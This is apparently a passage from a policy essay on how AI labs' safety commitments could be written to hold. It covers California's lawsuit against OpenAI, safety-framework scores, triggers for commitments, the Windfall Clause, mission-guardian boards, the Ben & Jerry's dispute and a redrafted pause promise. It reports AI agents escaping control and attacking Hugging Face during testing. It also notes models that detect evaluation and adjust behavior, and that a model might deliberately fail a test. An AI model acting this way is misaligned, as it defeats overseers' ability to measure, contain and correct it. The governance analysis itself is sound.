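The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper supervision. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity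 failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models, which helps OpenAI argue that the problem is hard. But if a court finds that OpenAI ignored its own warnings or described its safeguards inaccurately, the fact that other labs have the same problem doesn't excuse that conduct.

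Bonta chose two laws that apply to any business. One prohibits unfair competition, including deceptive statements to the public, and the other covers public nuisances. He could instead have accused OpenAI of breaking the memorandum, which sends disputes to the same San Francisco court, but his choice was probably sensible. He can prove deception by comparing what OpenAI told people with what it did, whereas to prove a breach of the duty to consider only the mission, he would have to show what the directors were thinking.

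The size of any fine is hard to predict because it depends on how a judge counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a million misled users, it would be $5 billion. California is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, and for court orders requiring it to change how it tests its models.

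Bonta wrote in a November 22 newsletter, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". That is close to an accusation of goal displacement, but no court had ruled on any part of the suit by early December. If California gets the orders it wants, a judge could punish OpenAI for running its tests carelessly, whether or not its directors objected. But the judge could not use these laws to make OpenAI share the benefits of AGI, because a company can fail to share them without deceiving anyone or creating a nuisance.

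## How could a safety commitment be written to hold after the milestone?

A promise to slow down costs an AI lab little while it has few customers. Once the lab is selling a powerful model to millions of people, with a rival two months behind, delaying its next model by six months could cost it billions of dollars. The directors who have to keep the promise may also not be the people who made it. Anyone drafting a safety commitment should therefore expect that, when it applies, the lab will have strong reasons to interpret it narrowly and good lawyers to help it do so.

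The drafter of a safety commitment must decide six things: what condition brings it into force, who judges whether that condition has been met, what the lab must then do, who may amend the commitment, who may enforce it, and who pays for the oversight. A poor choice on any one of these can be enough to let the lab avoid the commitment.

### Where commitments usually fail

Most of the labs' published promises are weak on several of the six. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.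 The scores measure only what companies wrote down, which is all outsiders can hold them to, and some companies have rewritten their policies since.

The triggering conditions often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a measurable limit, a lab under pressure can decide that a risk it would once have called severe is now acceptable. Many policies also left it unclear who would make the final decision. For serious steps such as a pause, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", which lets them carry on without breaking their commitment.

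Stelling and colleagues also found companies that had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, which is a danger whenever a lab can amend its commitments alone. Enforcement is also weak. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy, and a lab with revenue of $50 million a day takes in that much in about half an hour.

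How overseers are funded gets the least attention. They need staff, computers and people who understand the models, and a lab that pays for these can cut them just when the overseers become inconvenient. Even a written right to resources, such as the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has, helps only if the overseers use it.

### Dates, measurements and declarations

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it can fail near a milestone |
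|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone can check it | The dangerous system may arrive years earlier or later |
| A measured capability | It follows the danger | The lab, or the model itself, may influence the result |
| Declared AGI | It can cover abilities nobody thought to test | Whoever makes the declaration can hurry it or put it off |

Among triggers for a safety commitment, a declaration of AGI has the worst record. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test for AGI in 2023, changed who would judge it in 2025, and dropped the trigger in 2026. They replaced it with dates, which are much harder to dispute but have no connection to danger. If a lab had promised in 2020 to stop for a safety review on January 1, 2030, that promise would not have required a review when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

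A measured threshold is better for safety because it can pair a danger with a precaution. Suppose a lab promises that once a model can break into a well-protected network without help, it won't train a larger one until outside experts have tried for 30 days to steal the model and failed. Both halves of that promise can be tested, but the test results may be unreliable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. Publishing the results doesn't help if the model has distorted them. Rost offers the paper's broader conclusions as hypotheses, but this difficulty alone could defeat any threshold that depends on a model showing its full ability.

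A drafter can reduce the problem by giving the commitment two triggers, so that it takes effect when the first is met. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its board seats this way. It was due to choose a majority of the directors by May 2027 or after the company had raised $6 billion, and the company raised the money years before that date. A safety commitment could likewise combine a capability test with a date by which outside experts must review the lab, even if no model has passed the test.

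### The Windfall Clause

Some promises avoid the difficulty of defining AGI by using money as the trigger. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues at Oxford, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit early to donating part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

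Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe about $24 billion on the slice taxed at 1% and $464 billion on the slice taxed at 20%. The total of $488 billion is just under a tenth of its profit. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company signing today would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $120 billion, a level only a handful of companies have ever reached.

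The clause is cheap to sign early. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, after discounting for the long wait before any payment. That was some 60% more than the most generous American corporation gave away in cash in 2015. With a 50% chance, the expected cost would be about $32 billion, and more if the payments were closer. Directors who signed after the breakthrough would also have a harder time defending the decision in court, because courts judge a corporate gift by what the directors knew when they promised it. By similar reasoning, Facebook could properly give Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005 that later made him more than $5 billion.

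The proposal also includes small payments as a company's profits approach the main threshold, partly to test whether the arrangement works. Safety commitments could be tested early in the same way. A lab that has stopped training for a week as a drill will know who has to give the order and which contracts make stopping difficult.

O'Keefe and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that elected governments might do better to tax the profits, though companies can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can more easily cross borders. The second is that companies might use accounting tricks or loopholes to avoid paying, and the proposal leaves most of the monitoring and enforcement to later work. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' profits, then removed the cap before it had cost investors anything. Even a perfectly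 enforced clause would only share out the gains, so a lab could comply fully and still build a dangerous system recklessly.

### Special shares and foundation owners

Other designs try to put the right people in charge and let them decide. A lab can give special voting shares to people with no financial stake, as Anthropic did with its trust. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" because they choose their own successors and investors can't vote them out. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors and whose mission was sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

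Special shares carry only the powers that the company's other documents leave to them. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its certificate provided that certain matters could require the consent of either an investors' director or at least 61% of the board. The trust that held the special shares could choose four of the seven directors, or 57%, so those four couldn't approve such matters alone. A large enough majority of stockholders could also override the trust. Its legal designers intended the required majority to grow over time, partly because the company would need to be more firmly committed as its technology became more powerful. It is sensible to make any safety promise harder to amend over time, since the pressure to amend it will grow too.

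Fried and Reiter expect that investors would remove the guardians only if the guardians were being unreasonable, and not if humanity really were at risk. But investors and guardians would probably disagree about whether humanity was at risk, and the investors would stand to gain from deciding that the risk was small.

Foundation ownership has a longer record. Foundations control the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and own the German optics company Carl Zeiss. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that research has found such companies fairly profitable and better able to resist short-term pressure. They do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers and think of themselves as "virtual owners", an idea associated with the Danish economist Steen Thomsen and Henry Hansmann.

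This record is weaker evidence about AI safety than it seems. Fried and Reiter point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research with money from the company, so it wants much the same thing as the other shareholders. In October 2025, after a dispute with the foundation, the company's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave, but the foundation was using its power to push for faster changes that would help the business recover. A foundation protecting the public from AI might instead have to stop the company's best-selling product. Companies such as Bosch and Patagonia can give up profit more easily because they have no outside investors, but a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars can't follow their example.

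The OpenAI Foundation's mission can require it to refuse profit, but its wealth depends on the company's shares. Fried and Reiter think this could make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit, because doing so would leave them less money to give to causes they favor.

### What happened to Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed by contract to an unusually independent board. Nine of the 11 directors were independent. They elected their own successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand. Unilever appointed the other two directors and the chief executive, and controlled finance and operations. For two decades, the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the directors, their objections in 2008 stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

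In July 2021, the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell securities of its parent company, Unilever, and Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, though it had also just published disappointing results. A year later, Unilever gave its Israeli licensee the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. People usually worry that guardians will give in to investors, but this case suggests they can also do too much. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

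The contract was vague on the issue that divided the two sides. It allowed the social mission to evolve as long as it stayed consistent with the company's history. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict went beyond that history, which mostly concerned farming, the environment and charity. The directors said that ending the sales was part of their job, and no neutral party was responsible for deciding who was right.

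Later events exposed other gaps in the contract. In 2025, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation lost its company funding, about $5 million a year, after Unilever said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit. Unilever then moved the brand into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which removed board chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

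The directors had already sued, but in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. According to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026), the judge held that under the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the foundation had a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments.

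Days later, the company named three new independent directors and signaled it would replace the foundation. Its co-founder Ben Cohen called the appointments improper, but a spokesperson said they gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation plans to suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins in court (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*). Magnum says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

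Fried and Reiter conclude that companies should be wary of powerful guardians. The case also supports nearly the opposite view, that these guardians had too little power to do their job. They could object to a decision, but the owner controlled the money and the chief executive, and could apparently rewrite the rules about who sat on the board. The arrangement lasted 20 years because neither side had forced a serious disagreement to a resolution. A lab's safety board could seem to work for just as long, then fail the first time it tried to block an important model.

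### Financial pressure from staff and suppliers

A better contract might have protected Ben & Jerry's board from its owner, but an AI lab's board faces pressure from other people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies lose their social aims. Each shareholder owns too little to feel responsible for a sale, so even those who care about the aims may sell to a bidder who would abandon them for profit. Directors who want to keep control therefore abandon the aims before a bidder can. The usual remedies, such as special shares and charitable boards, protect directors from shareholders.

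*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had protected themselves against ordinary shareholders, when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own part of the company and whom it can't do without. An ordinary shareholder can sell or complain, but Microsoft supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, and Altman once said that losing them would effectively paralyze the company's work. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire him in 2023 and no shareholders to answer to, but pressure from the staff and Microsoft brought him back within days.

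The chapter suggests changing what employees and shareholders gain from growth. A lab could give employees more shares after three years if it met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it didn't. Someone would have to measure safety, though, and three years is too short if the harm appears after ten. A lab could also raise money through debt that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Shareholders would then lose something by pushing the lab away from its mission. It would be hard to find enough lenders who would accept such terms, particularly for a company that needs as much money as OpenAI.

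The chapter describes its account of the 2023 crisis as partly speculation, and Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small counterexample. But a longer pause would test the staff's loyalty much more, and a drafter should plan for that. For example, the lab could set aside money to pay its researchers through a pause, so that they would have less reason to move to a competitor.

### Fixed rules and room for judgment

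A fixed rule protects a lab from the temptation to carry on, but it also preserves any mistakes in the rule. If a lab had promised in 2020 to test every model larger than GPT-3 for a year before release, it would since have spent years testing systems that nobody now considers dangerous. A lab with discretion could have dropped the rule because it had learned more or because a rival was catching up, and outsiders would have had trouble telling which was the real reason.

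The best compromise is probably to fix the procedure but leave room for judgment about the technology. A commitment could set out who decides, how quickly they must decide and what they must publish, while letting the decision-makers replace a test that has become useless. The lab could tighten the commitment at any time but loosen it only after a long notice period, and could not loosen it at all after the triggering condition had been met. The lab would then have to argue for a weaker rule before it knew whether it would be ahead of or behind its competitors when the rule applied.

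A promise to pause can still go wrong. During the pause, a lab might discover that the safest way to fix a dangerous flaw is to train a replacement model, which the pause forbids. The promise would need an exception for that, and people other than the lab's managers would have to approve its use. Those people would come under heavy pressure to approve it too often.

### A promise to pause or assist, redrafted

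OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer rival and help it instead. This promise is a good one to redraft because it left many of the six choices open. The numbers below are only examples.

| Choice | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | Any company's model completes 50 of 100 unseen research projects, each of which took a skilled person at least a month |
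| Judge | Nobody named | Three experts with no financial interest in AI, chosen by California's attorney general, who test the models every six months |
| Action | Stop competing and assist; details to be agreed case by case | Within 7 days of a published pass, stop all training of new models for 180 days and publish the lab's safety methods |
| Amendment | No procedure | Tighten at any time; loosen with a year's notice and the judges' consent, but never during a pause |
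| Enforcement | Nobody named | The attorney general and a named nonprofit can each ask a court to order a stop |
| Payment | Not mentioned | The lab deposits five years of the judges' costs before the promise takes effect |

The judges would test the models that rivals sell to the public and the lab's own best model, released or not. If the lab failed to hand over its model, the judges would count that as a pass, so the lab couldn't avoid a pause by refusing the test. They would also inspect the lab's computing records each week and publish whether it was training a new model.

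Suppose the judges announced on March 1 that a rival's model had completed 53 projects. The lab would have to stop training by March 8 and could not restart until September 4. If the judges' next weekly notice reported that the lab was still training, anyone could see that it had broken its promise, without having to decide whether the rival had built AGI or shared the lab's values. The redraft has the lab publish its safety methods instead of helping the rival privately, because publishing would not require an agreement that might break antitrust law. The rival would get less help, but every other lab would get some too.

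The redraft also has weaknesses. A model might deliberately fail the test, or the lab might improve an old model until it was nearly as capable as a new one. The 180-day pause might end before anyone had solved the problem that justified it. The promise would bind only the company that signed it, so rivals could overtake the lab during the pause, and its researchers could leave to work for them.

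Enforcement would still depend on people who could change their minds. An attorney general might decline to enforce the agreement if a long pause threatened jobs or the state's pension funds, which is why the redraft gives a nonprofit its own right to sue. But the nonprofit might run out of money, or Congress might override the agreement. The most serious weakness is that a lab has to agree to sign in the first place. In 2018, OpenAI could make its promise without giving up much because AGI seemed distant and the wording was loose. A lab that signed the redraft in December 2026 might have to stop within months, so the labs most willing to sign would probably be those that already intended to pause.
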